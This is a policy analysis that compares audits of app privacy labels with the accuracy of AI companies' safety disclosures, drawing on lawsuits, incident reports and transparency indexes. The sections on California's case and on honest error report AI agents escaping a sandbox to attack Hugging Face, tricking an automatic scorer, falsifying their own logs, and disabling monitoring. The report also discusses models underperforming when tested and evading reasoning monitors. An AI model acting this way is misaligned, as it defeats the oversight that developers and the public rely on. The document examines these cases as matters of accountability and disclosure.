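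Some labels were wrong because Apple defines familiar words in unusual, narrow ways and many of the developers assumed the general meaning. This mistake can make a label report too much or too little. A developer who thinks "tracking" includes recording which screens a user opens would declare tracking that Apple's definition excludes. A developer who thinks data are collected only when they reach the developer's own server would leave out everything an analytics kit sends to its maker.

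In *Unpacking Privacy Labels*, Khandelwal and colleagues found the second mistake on Android. They emailed developers whose labels looked odd or had recently changed, received 889 usable replies, and analyzed 225 of them in detail. One developer wrote that his app collected only anonymous analytics through Firebase and added, "Hence, we chose that we do not collect data." Google's rules required him to declare these analytics. Others struggled with the form's language. At one company, an administrator whose first language was not English answered a question without understanding the word "ephemerally".

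In the same study, 41% of the developers who said in their emails that they collected no data had a label declaring that they did. Khandelwal and colleagues count these as discrepancies, but some of the labels may well be right. A developer whose app includes an advertising kit can truthfully write "we don't collect anything", meaning their own company, while correctly declaring on the label what the kit collects.

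In Khedkar and colleagues' survey, developers were fairly confident that they knew what data their apps collected, but much less confident that they could translate this into Google's categories. Fifteen of the 41 developers didn't sort their data into the categories at all. The researchers suggest that these developers might tick everything, tick nothing or guess. Some of the 15 thought the form hardly applied to them because their app was simple or collected no personal data. That may be true, but it is hard for a developer to know without checking.

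The person filling in the form may also know little about the code. More than half of the developers in Alomar and colleagues' survey left the task to a non-technical team. When the same researchers tested children's apps, they found 113 that sent device IDs but declared "user IDs". That mistake has no obvious benefit for the developer, so it is good evidence of honest confusion. Researchers have built tools to reduce such errors, including *Matcha* (2024), a plug-in for code editors.

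### Declaring too much

Developers also declare data that they don't collect. *Unpacking Privacy Labels* reports that 11.5% of all the apps studied declared precise location on their labels but never asked for permission to read it. It also describes more than 3,500 Android apps whose developers ticked at least six of Google's seven purposes for every kind of data they declared. The label for Workplace from Meta, an office messaging app, listed the same six purposes for text messages, music files and the list of installed apps.

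Some errors come from confusion, but some developers over-report because it is safe. One told Khandelwal and colleagues that Google looks for data that an app sends without declaring but doesn't penalize over-reporting, so he declared data such as telephone numbers that his apps never collected. Another said that his app collected nothing, but that Google would not publish it until he wrote that it collected data.

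Some developers rely on Google's review to catch their mistakes. "Sometimes we know the answer, sometimes we choose at random," one developer told Alomar and colleagues, adding that they then wait for Google's decision and fix whatever is wrong. But Google tells developers that its review "is not designed to verify the accuracy and completeness" of the declarations, so a form that passes may still contain mistakes that Google didn't notice.

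Over-reporting is nearly as harmful as omission to a user comparing two apps, because it makes a careful developer who ticks every box look worse than a careless one who discloses nothing. Stricter checks that look only for omissions can make labels less informative, because they encourage over-reporting.

### What the rules allow developers to leave out

Some data are missing from labels because the rules exempt them, so an omission is not always the developer's mistake. Google's exemptions for service providers, brief processing and consent probably matter most.

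The developer decides whether an outside analytics company counts as a "service provider", based on a contract that neither users nor auditors see. The developer has an obvious reason to say it does, because the data are then still listed as collected, but users can't see from the label that another company receives them.

Developers must include on their form data that a server processes only briefly, such as a location used to fetch a weather forecast, but Google leaves such data off the public label. This exemption does not cover advertising profiles, which Google says developers must always declare.

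The exemption for consent is harder to defend, because users see the consent request only after installing the app, while the label is supposed to help them decide whether to install it.

Apple requires developers to declare data collected on web pages shown inside the app, but not data collected after the app sends the user to an ordinary browser. Xiao and colleagues found 169 apps that passed sensitive data to 124 addresses through the browser. When a user opened the Brazilian bank Banco ABC's app, it launched the browser and put the phone's precise coordinates into the web address. The bank's page then passed the coordinates on to 50 addresses, including some belonging to advertising companies. The app's label did not mention location. The researchers call this an abuse of the rule, though the bank may have complied with its literal wording.

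### Labels that nobody updates

A label can also be accurate when the developer writes it and become false later. For *Longitudinal Analysis of Privacy Labels in the Apple App Store*, Balash, Ali and colleagues (2023) copied any labels on about 1.6 million apps almost every week from July 2021 to October 2022. By the end, about 1.1 million apps had labels, but only 18,698 of them, less than 2%, had changed the headings on theirs. The researchers suspect that developers fill in the form once and then forget about it.

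Developers also seem to take less care when they have to fill in the form to publish an update. Of those who added their first label with a new version of the app, when Apple requires one, 50% chose Data Not Collected, compared with 42% of those who added one voluntarily. The two groups may differ in other ways, but this is roughly what one would expect if some developers pick the quickest answer.

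U-Haul, which rents out moving vans, kept the label Data Not Collected on its app until May 2022, although customers used the app to open accounts and pay. Its next label was better but still left out contact and payment details. In October 2021, First Command Bank replaced a detailed label with Data Not Collected, although its app still let customers view accounts and move money. Balash and colleagues conclude that the bank knew the new label was false. That seems likely, but an employee could have produced the same label by clicking the wrong answer.

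Alsahdi, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Because I didn’t touch these and even don’t know why I should*, extended the record to four years and found that 51,364 of 926,240 apps, less than 6%, had changed their labels. They point out that an unchanged label may still be accurate, since an app may keep the same practices for years. But developers who changed their labels often said they had done so because they had added or removed advertising or analytics kits, and it is hard to believe that so few apps did this in four years. The changes also did little to bring the labels closer to the apps' privacy policies.

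On Google's store, by contrast, *Unpacking Privacy Labels* reports that developers of about 40% of apps updated their labels at least once between June 2022 and May 2023. Part of the difference must come from timing, since Google's form was new and developers were still learning to use it. But Google was also sending warnings, and several developers said they had revised their labels only because Google threatened to reject their next update.

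### What advertising auctions reveal

Interviews and emails depend on what developers are willing to admit. *Existence, Antecedents and Consequences of Non-Compliance in Mobile App Markets* (Kesler, Skiera and colleagues, 2024) used advertising industry records instead.

Developers of free apps usually sell advertising space by automatic auction, one view at a time. One company runs the auction for the developer, and another bids on behalf of advertisers. The app can include the phone's advertising identifier in the offer, and advertisers pay more when it does because they can target that user. The bidding company receives these offers, so its records show how often each app passes on the identifier.

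Kesler and colleagues obtained such records from a large bidding company that handles more than 100 billion offers a day. They picked 852 apps available in both Apple's and Google's stores, about three quarters of them games, and examined them in 19 countries in November 2023. An app failed if its label did not mention the device ID but more than 5% of its offers included it. They chose 5% to allow for technical glitches, and got similar results with 0% and 10%. The method tests only one kind of data, but it uses records from real users' phones, so it doesn't miss what happens after login, as a tool stuck at the login screen would.

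About 40% of the apps failed at least once, 17% in Apple's store and 33% in Google's. This is a strict standard, because the researchers observed each app in up to 19 countries and through an average of seven auction companies. On average, an app failed in 11% of its observations in Apple's store and 29% in Google's.

Tracking pays well. In the United States, an offer from an iPhone with the identifier fetches 74% more than one without it. Take an app that sends the identifier with 60% of its offers, and suppose that an offer without it earns $1. The average price is then

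0.60 × $1.74 + 0.40 × $1.00 = $1.444,

or 44.4% more than if the app never sent the identifier. Across all the apps that failed, the average gain was about 10% in Apple's store and 70% in Google's. Apple's figure is lower partly because iPhone users can refuse tracking when an app asks, so the identifier is available for far fewer of them.

These percentages, however, measure the gain from tracking, not the gain from hiding it. Kesler and colleagues compare each app with a version of itself that stops sending the identifier. But an honest developer could also keep sending it and say so on the label. That developer would keep the advertising income and lose only the users whom the label puts off. A false label is therefore worth either the income from tracking or the income the developer would lose by admitting to it, whichever is smaller.

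### When misreporting pays

Kesler and colleagues explain the developers' behavior with the economist Gary Becker's theory of crime, in which people break a rule when they expect to gain more than they lose. Let *G* be the gain from a false label, *p* the chance of detection, *F* the fine and *L* the sales that the developer loses when the truth comes out. Misreporting pays when

*G* > *p* × (*F* + *L*).

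Suppose an Android game would earn $1 million a year from advertising without the identifier. With the average gain of 70%, it earns $1.7 million, so *G* is $0.7 million. If the chance of detection is 5%, the fine and lost sales together must exceed $0.7 million ÷ 0.05 = $14 million to deter the developer. That is more than eight times everything the game earns in a year from advertising, and a small company could not pay it. With the same honest income and Apple's average gain of 10%, *G* is $0.1 million:

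| Chance of detection | Loss needed to deter, Google's store | Loss needed to deter, Apple's store |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $14 million | $2 million |
| 25% | $2.8 million | $0.4 million |
| 50% | $1.4 million | $0.2 million |

More frequent checks reduce the penalty needed, which matters when the offender is too small to pay a large one. If declaring the tracking would have lost the developer only, say, $0.2 million in business, *G* falls to that amount, and a $4 million penalty would be enough at a 5% chance of detection. The amounts in the table are therefore best read as upper limits.

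The actual penalties are probably far below any of these amounts. Both stores can remove an app or ban its developer, but Kesler and colleagues describe the enforcement as mostly reactive, driven by complaints and press reports. The warning that one developer passed on to Khandelwal and colleagues gave a deadline for correcting the label and threatened action only after that. If a developer who is caught for the first time only has to spend a few minutes correcting the form, *F* is close to zero, and *L* is too if there is no bad publicity. Even certain detection would then not deter developers from trying a false label first.

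### Ignorance or choice

Most researchers who have studied developers blame ignorance for inaccurate labels. The computer scientist Lorrie Cranor, who took part in the interviews with the 12 iPhone developers, wrote in Communications of the ACM in 2022 that some developers may misrepresent their practices on purpose, but that even those who try to be accurate have trouble. Alsahdi and colleagues attribute errors more to uncertainty, scattered responsibility and poor tools than to intent. *The Overview of Privacy Labels and their Compatibility with Privacy Policies* (2023), an earlier paper by Khandelwal's team, describes developers who cared about their users' privacy but lacked the means to write accurate labels.

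These studies are good at finding honest mistakes but nearly useless for estimating how many developers lie. Khandelwal's team contacted 30,000 developers to get 889 usable replies, and Alsahdi and colleagues got 128 from 7,000 emails. A developer who had deliberately published a false label would have little reason to answer a university's questions about it. Several developers told Alsahdi and colleagues that they valued the label as marketing, which gives them a motive to make it look good.

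Kesler and colleagues think the errors they found are more deliberate. They argue that passing on an advertising identifier is a commercial decision, and the pattern of errors looks selective. Developers of more than 30% of the apps declared the identifier in one store but not the other. Apps also contradicted their labels slightly less often with users in the European Union, where privacy fines are higher. Five months later, in April 2024, 95% of the observations were the same, so few of the errors were temporary accidents.

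Each of these facts also has an innocent explanation. The two stores ask different questions, so a confused developer could easily give inconsistent answers. An advertising kit may treat European users differently without the developer's involvement, and some kits send the identifier unless the developer changes a setting. In Alomar and colleagues' survey, a quarter of developers were unfamiliar with such settings. Kesler and colleagues also found that failures depended heavily on which auction companies an app used, which suggests that the kits contributed as much as the developers did. Developers of apps with more or better ratings, who should have more reputation to lose, were no more honest than the rest. Developers of older apps were more honest, and they have had longer to learn the rules.

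Ignorance and carelessness probably explain most of the individual errors that audits find. Many of these errors involve diagnostic data of little commercial value, and developers also err by declaring too much. Deliberate mislabeling is probably more common where the data earn money, as advertising identifiers do, and among the 347 iPhone apps whose developers declared advertising data as necessary for the app to function. No study has measured how many false labels are deliberate.

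The distinction is also blurred because a developer can choose to remain ignorant. Checking an app's traffic takes time and skill, and is worthwhile only if it costs less than the expected penalty for a wrong label, which is currently small. A developer who installs an advertising kit, never checks what it sends and ticks "Data Not Collected" has not exactly lied, but has saved money by not checking. SB 53's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith raises the same problem for AI companies. Its effect will depend largely on how much testing a court thinks a reasonable company would have done.

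## How accurate AI developers' safety disclosures have been

The evidence on AI safety disclosures consists of disputes over what OpenAI and its competitors published, a few tests by outsiders, and surveys that count how much companies disclose without testing whether it is true. It can't be used to calculate a failure rate like those for privacy labels. Omissions and vague promises are common in this evidence, and proven falsehoods are rare. The rarity of proven falsehoods is weak evidence of honesty, because outsiders can seldom observe what the disclosures describe.

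### What an outsider could find false

AI developers make four main kinds of statement about safety, and an outsider would need different evidence to refute each:

| Statement | Example | What an outsider can check | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test results | the model can hack well-defended systems without help | the same ability, given access to the model | the company's own test questions, and any runs it left out |
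| Safeguards in place | the model resists "jailbreaks", prompts written to get around its refusals | the public version's refusals | monitoring inside the company |
| Procedures followed | the company assessed the model before release | whether its published documents agree with each other | whether it did the work, and how well |
| Incidents | the company's AI agents attacked another firm | the victim's account | incidents that no outsider noticed |

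Outsiders can test only some of the claims in OpenAI's documents on GPT-6 Astra, a model it released in September 2026. In the system card, OpenAI describes Astra as much more resistant to jailbreaks than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which anyone with access to both models can check by attacking them. OpenAI also describes monitoring everything the model does, including its written reasoning, and blocking internal use until the model passes an evaluation of whether it behaves as intended, but outsiders can't see how well either measure works. In its shorter safety overview, OpenAI reports that Astra responds more safely to difficult requests, some of them drawn from real use. Outsiders don't have those requests, so they could run only a similar test.

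The three kinds of error from the label audits also apply to AI safety disclosures: neglect (the developer disclosed nothing), contrary disclosure (its statement conflicts with the facts) and inadequate disclosure (its statement is true but incomplete). Since system cards have no fixed list of contents, a critic usually has to rely on the developer's own promises to determine what a card should contain.

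### The risk tiers missing from OpenAI's system cards

The Midas Project alleges that OpenAI broke SB 53 at least three times in 2026. Its complaint about risk tiers resembles a privacy label audit, because the group compared a list of items OpenAI had promised with what the company published. Nolan and Forlini report that the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September neither assign nor mention risk tiers.

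The omission is easy to confirm, but whether OpenAI broke a promise depends on the wording of its commitments. According to its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI uses tiers to estimate risks "where appropriate and practicable", reviews them before accepting a model's risks, and publishes "details of these assessments" in system cards or other reports. OpenAI never plainly promises to publish the tier itself. For harmful manipulation, it defines no tiers and calls its approach exploratory.

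OpenAI told Nolan and Forlini that its older policy, the Preparedness Framework, remains the foundation of its approach, and that the newer document explains how its practices fit the legal requirements. The company did rate the models under the older policy. It rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for hacking, and the first condition for that rating has the same wording as the first condition for tier 3 in the newer framework, so readers who compare the two can still work out the hacking tier.

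The reader can't do this for loss of control. The Preparedness Framework has no such category, as the Midas Project points out, although it covers the related danger of AI that improves itself. Yet OpenAI writes in the newer framework that it currently estimates the likelihood and severity of harm from loss of control. Unless that estimate appears in another document, OpenAI either left it out of the cards or never made it, in which case the newer framework is inaccurate. This is the most serious part of the complaint, because GPT-5.6 Sol was among the models that escaped OpenAI's control in July 2026.

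### Promises that depend on a definition

The Midas Project had accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 once before, in February 2026, over the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model that OpenAI rated "High" for cybersecurity risk. Nolan (2026) explains in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the Preparedness Framework requires special safeguards to prevent such models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project said that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without these safeguards.

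OpenAI replied that a model needs these safeguards only if it combines high cybersecurity risk with the ability to work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. The company admitted its framework was "ambiguous" on this point and said it had clarified its meaning in the system card. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, read the documents and found no ambiguity.

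The system card disclosed more than the dispute suggests, but readers had to get far into it to find this out. In the Midas Project's own account, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher reports that OpenAI announced in the introduction that it was "activating associated safeguards", but acknowledged on page 29 that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. Anyone who read only the introduction would have come away with the wrong idea and missed the grounds for objection on page 29.

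The claim that the model lacked autonomy is harder to judge. OpenAI said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests and its experts' judgment. The Midas Project objected that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks on its own. OpenAI may have reported its tests accurately and still have been wrong about the model's autonomy.

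Gallagher also describes a framework that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published in August 2025. It ruled out releasing any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9% of the time on the test. The company said the threshold didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Outsiders could see the conflict because the score was public and the limit was a number. Broken promises are easier to detect when the promises are precise, so a cautious legal department has a reason to prefer vague ones.

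### California's case against OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking problems escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI repeatedly made misleading assurances to the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure "sandboxes", closed environments that a model shouldn't be able to leave. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of the escape for weeks and broke its own internal policies. If a court agreed, this would be contrary disclosure, a more serious charge than leaving out a tier.

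*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri, who said that the suit appears to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He described an "extensive and transparent effort" since July, including detailed technical and independent reports and stronger safeguards. This answers the charge of secrecy better than the charge of deception, because it concerns what OpenAI did after the attack, while Bonta's complaint is largely about what OpenAI had promised before it.

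No court has ruled on any of this yet, but some of the facts are undisputed because OpenAI published them in a 37-page report in August. Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) gives the timeline. The attack peaked between July 11 and 13, and Hugging Face announced it on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether its own data were affected. OpenAI did not find evidence that its agents were responsible until July 20, and it said so publicly a day later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that OpenAI failed to act on several warnings, including an alert from a security monitoring tool on June 27.

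In the framework it published in May, OpenAI wrote, "Model execution is sandboxed, with restricted egress by default" (egress is outgoing network traffic). It also wrote that its "environments are continuously monitored". Both statements could have been literally true in July, since there was a sandbox and monitoring tools were running, but these safeguards didn't work well enough. An accurate statement that a safeguard exists can therefore give a false impression of how safe a model is. Much of the California case may depend on whether OpenAI promised that its safeguards existed or that they worked.

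Bonta also alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. The figure is hard to interpret without a definition of "lost control", which could cover anything from a minor breach of instructions to a cyberattack. If the figure is right, the public knows about only some of the incidents. Hugging Face noticed the July attack because it was the victim, but when an agent breaks a rule inside OpenAI's own network, there is no outside victim to report it.

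### Who checked the incident report

At OpenAI's request, the research groups METR and Redwood Research published their own 91-page analysis of the attack on the same day as the company's report. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 records of agents' activity, including the agents' written reasoning. The groups found that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it. This corrected a common account in which the agents were looking for the answers to the hacking test. Forlini reports that the agents had already found a way to produce answers without solving the problems.

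This is much more scrutiny than an app's privacy label normally gets, but it is not an audit in the sense used here, because OpenAI chose part of the evidence. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only July 7 to 13, although the agents' activities leading up to the attack began in May. METR thanked OpenAI for the data and called the arrangement an excellent precedent.

OpenAI's own report is also incomplete. Forlini points out that it omits the instructions the researchers gave the agents, which readers would need to judge whether the test encouraged the behavior. In August, 15 state attorneys general asked OpenAI for more details and Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena, according to CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site.

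### Florida's case over advertising

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, 2026, mainly over how the company had marketed ChatGPT. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI promoted the chatbot as safe, trustworthy and reliable when it was not. It also objects that certain advertisements don't mention that ChatGPT can make mistakes, an omission that would count as neglect in the terms of the label audits. As evidence of unreliability, it cites an international study in which chatbots including ChatGPT made errors in about 45% of their answers about world events.

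OpenAI had not immediately responded when Associated Press' *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* (2026) reported the suit. Boone reports that in October the company answered similar suits from several states by saying it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would continue to improve the model.

A claim that a product is "reliable" is harder to disprove than a claim about what data an app collects. An auditor who records GPS coordinates leaving a phone can show that a label omitting location is wrong. An error rate of 45% shows that chatbots are often wrong about the news, but a court would still have to decide how many errors a product can make before its maker may no longer call it reliable. The claims at issue are also very different from those in a system card, so even a clear victory for Florida would reveal little about whether OpenAI's published test results are accurate.

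### A rating that outside tests supported

Outsiders have also tested one of OpenAI's most alarming disclosures. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, announced that Astra was the first model to reach the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. By OpenAI's definition, a model can reach this level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, critical systems, without human help. The company had rated GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower, at "High".

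The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, built a simulated company network called Zero Energy with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models broke into the network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, the fastest of which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used an estimated $50 of computing. The Astra models' success is consistent with the "Critical" rating because they needed no human help, and GPT-5.6 Sol's failure suggests that OpenAI's two levels reflect a real difference between the models.

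The institute tested the models with their cybersecurity safeguards switched off, which is the right way to measure what a model can do. But the simulation had no security team to respond to the attack, and a setup error gave the models a head start, so a real network might have resisted better. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Irregular, a company that tests AI for security risks, found that the model could consistently exploit serious flaws in a range of targets but didn't succeed against fully hardened ones. This is also less clear support for OpenAI's rating, because OpenAI's definition refers to "hardened" systems. Either the two companies use the word differently or OpenAI rated the model somewhat too high.

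If it did, it erred on the side of caution. OpenAI writes that it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out. An app developer who ticks every box to be safe makes the label less useful, and a company that gave every model the top rating would make its ratings less useful too. A high rating is more burdensome than a ticked box, however, because it commits the company to stronger safeguards. It also advertises how capable the model is, so the company has reasons both to underrate and to overrate its models.

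The institute's test supports OpenAI's unwelcome disclosure about what Astra can do with its safeguards off. The result is little evidence that the safeguards are as strong as OpenAI reports, a reassuring claim that matters more to anyone affected by the released model.

### What the transparency indexes count

Several research groups compare how much information AI companies publish. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers out of 100. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.7. IBM scored highest, at 95, and xAI and the image-generator company Midjourney scored lowest, at 14 each. OpenAI lost 14 points, Meta 29 and the French company Mistral 37, while Amazon, Anthropic and Google each lost between two and six.

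Some of the fall comes from changes to the index. The researchers revised the questions and added companies, including some low scorers. They also had to gather information themselves on six companies that had not submitted reports, among them Anthropic. Even so, they found that some companies had stopped disclosing certain information. AI21 Labs, one of the highest scorers, published its computing and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

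The index's findings on test results are the most relevant to accuracy. Companies tend to report many evaluations but, according to Wan and colleagues, often give too little detail for anyone else to repeat them. None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests. A model that has already seen the questions can score well by remembering the answers, so a developer could publish a correct score and still mislead readers about what the model can do.

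Disclosure is thinner for products built on these models. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) searched for 45 pieces of public information on each of 30 AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks largely by themselves. They found nothing for 17% of all entries (227 of 1,350) and 56% of the entries on safety (135 of 240). Only four agents came with safety evaluations of the agent itself rather than the underlying model. The researchers gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, and only four of the 30 offered substantive comments.

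This is widespread neglect, but a blank entry doesn't prove that a company did no testing, and most of these companies had never promised to publish the information. Staufer and colleagues also didn't test the agents, so a filled entry could be false. An index of this kind is useful, but like a count of apps with privacy labels, it doesn't measure how many of the disclosures are accurate.

Other assessments concentrate on safety policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores companies' frameworks in four areas of risk management, with median scores between 16% and 21%. Some commitments had weakened over time without clear justification. Unless changes and the reasons for them are recorded, outsiders struggle to tell a sensible revision from a weakening of the commitment. In its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit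 that campaigns on AI risk, credits OpenAI with strong external testing and Anthropic with industry-leading transparency. It also urges Anthropic to restore the credibility of its commitments and to replace its qualitative thresholds with numerical ones.

### Which causes of label errors carry over

App developers often mislabel their apps because they don't know what third-party code collects. The companies that train the largest models have less of this excuse, since they build the models themselves. But companies that build products on somebody else's model face the same problem. Nearly all the agents that Staufer and colleagues examined run on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini.

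A product maker can't simply copy its supplier's safety results, because a model's behavior also depends on the software around it and the standing instructions it receives. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI investigated the July attack and found that its models' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold with the software and instructions used in ChatGPT. A company that put one of these models inside its own software couldn't assume the same reduction. If it repeated what its supplier published, it could be wrong about its own product, like the developer who followed Flurry's faulty advice on location data.

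Loose definitions cause problems in AI safety disclosures too. App developers struggle with definitions that Apple and Google wrote for everyone, whereas an AI developer writes its own and decides what they mean when a model comes close to a threshold. With GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI wrote the ambiguous rule, interpreted it, and benefited from that interpretation. An app developer who has never read Apple's definition of tracking can plausibly blame a misunderstanding, but that excuse is much weaker for a company explaining its own policy.

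Disclosures can also go out of date. Many app labels stay unchanged for years, whereas OpenAI released new models in February, March and April 2026 and again in the summer, so each card soon had a successor. But a card can become outdated if the developer updates the model before publishing the next one. In February, Google released an improved "Deep Think" mode for Gemini 3 that scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations after a material increase in performance. Gallagher reports that when the Midas Project asked about them, Google first said that the existing evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro applied, and later said that it had done additional ones.

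A week later, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that the new Deep Think had already been running on that model. If so, the public used it for seven days when only its predecessor's evaluation had been published. Google's private evaluations may have been thorough, but nobody outside the company could have known. The same problem arises when an app changes but its privacy label stays the same.

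OpenAI's rules allow similar delays. Every six months, the company decides whether to update its risk report for its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, even though people may keep using the older model after the new one is released.

The lesson from privacy labels that applies most clearly to AI developers is about incentives. App developers may lose some users if they admit to tracking, and AI developers may have to delay a release while their competitors go ahead if they admit that a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped to design Anthropic's safety policy, as saying that the older version created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky didn't believe that Anthropic had made unreasonable judgments as a result.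 He is an insider with a stake in the answer, but his account of the pressure is fairly convincing because he didn't need to mention it.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if it couldn't meet its own safety thresholds. To comply with SB 53, it had published a separate document, which Gallagher considers much thinner. App developers can't change the questions on privacy labels, because Apple and Google write them, but an AI company can replace a promise it finds hard to keep with an easier one and then accurately report that it kept its promises.

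### Why an honest developer can be wrong

App privacy labels and AI safety disclosures differ most in what they describe. An app's developer may not know what data the app sends, but could find out by recording its network traffic or asking the code's supplier. An AI model has no list of behaviors to look up. Its answers vary from one run to the next, and they also depend on the wording of the request, the tools the model can use and the time it has.

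This makes rare behavior easy to miss. Suppose a model deceives its user in one of every 1,000 tasks, at random, and its developer checks 500 tasks. The chance of seeing no deception at all is

0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61,

so the developer would more likely than not find nothing, and could honestly report that. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one case, it would need to check about 3,000 tasks. If customers then gave the model a million tasks a day, it would deceive them about 1,000 times daily. The calculation also assumes that the test tasks resemble the real ones, which is often untrue.

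The July attack is an example. OpenAI found that its agents misbehaved most when they had a task that might be impossible and a lot of time to work on it. A shorter test with solvable problems might have revealed little. In its framework, OpenAI treats a one-time test of a model's capabilities as a lower bound, since better tools or prompting may bring out more. Label audits also give lower bounds, but thorough testers can eventually open every screen of most apps, while nobody can try every prompt on a model.

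A model may also behave differently because it is being tested. At the lowest tier for loss of control in OpenAI's framework, a model can recognize an evaluation if prompted and may underperform when told to. At the next tier, it can reliably evade a variety of detection methods, including monitoring of its written reasoning. If a model did this, its developer would see reassuring results and publish them in good faith.

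METR and Redwood told Forlini that in July the agents put a large effort into altering the logs of their own actions so that the scorer would accept their answers as legitimate. Some app companies have used extra encryption to hide data from outside researchers, but these agents were tampering with evidence that their own developer might have relied on. According to Boone's description of Bonta's complaint, OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

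OpenAI published this against its own interest, which counts in its favor. It also means that the company's statements about monitoring could have been false before anyone there knew. An outside auditor with the same logs would have made the same mistake, so a disclosure can be inaccurate even when the company is honest and the auditor has access to its records.

Developers can reduce the risk of honest error by reporting test results instead of making general claims about a model's behavior. For example, a developer could report that testers found no deception in 3,000 tasks, and describe the prompts, tools and time limits used. If the logs are accurate, that report remains true even if the model later deceives a user, whereas a single such case would disprove the claim that the model does not deceive its users. Anyone with access to the model can also repeat the test.

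## Whether privacy labels change which apps people install

A false label does little harm if nobody acts on labels. The best evidence that people do act on them is market data showing that popular iPhone apps fell behind the same apps on Android after Apple's labels appeared. But in interviews and experiments, people misread the labels, and there is little sign that many look at them. The labels alone probably didn't cause all of the measured loss.

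### Comparing each app with its Android version

For well over a year, Apple's app store had privacy labels and Google's did not. In *The Supply and Demand for Data Privacy*, Bian, Ma and Tang (2023) treated this as a natural experiment. The iPhone and Android versions of an app usually do the same job, so a lockdown or a scandal should affect both. If installs of the iPhone version fall relative to the Android version when the label appears, the label is a plausible cause.

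The team started with the 10,000 apps that Americans downloaded most in 2020 and kept the 7,692 that existed in both stores. For weekly downloads and revenue from January 2020 to August 2021, it used estimates from Sensor Tower, a company that draws on its partners' records and public information such as store rankings. Apple required a label only when a developer updated an app, so labels appeared at different times. The staggered timing helps separate the labels' effect from anything that affected all iPhone apps in the same week.

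The method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts one change from another:

effect = (iPhone after − iPhone before) − (Android after − Android before).

The quantities are logarithms of downloads, so the differences between them are roughly percentage differences. In a presentation of the study, Bian and colleagues show the raw numbers for the apps that declare the most data. iPhones accounted for 60–61% of these apps' downloads before the label and 57–58% afterwards. Using the midpoints of these ranges, the number of iPhone downloads per Android download fell from 1.53 (60.5 ÷ 39.5) to 1.35 (57.5 ÷ 42.5), or by about 12%.

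The full calculation also allows for different trends in the two stores. Among apps that had a label by August 2021, the estimated average loss is 14% of weekly downloads and 15% of revenue from subscriptions and in-app purchases. The 95% range for downloads is wide, from about 6% to 22%. A 2024 conference abstract by Bian and colleagues repeats the 14% and 15% estimates.

These losses are relative to Android. In the regression behind the 14% figure, downloads of the Android versions rise by more than a fifth after the label date, beyond the general trend, while downloads of the iPhone versions rise by about 7%. The iPhone apps gained less than their Android versions, but the average app did not lose 14% of its earlier downloads.

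### Which apps lost the most

Apps with worse labels lost more, as expected if the labels caused the loss. Revenue fell by about 20% for apps that declared tracking and 9% for the rest. Downloads fell by about ten percentage points more for apps that declared tracking than for the others, whose loss was too small to distinguish from zero. The quarter of apps that declared the least data also had no significant drop in downloads. Declaring data for advertising or analytics was associated with larger losses of downloads, while declaring data for App Functionality made no clear difference.

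Downloads also seem to have fallen more when people had alternatives. The top 10% of apps by market share in each category lost about 8% of their downloads, while the others lost 14%.

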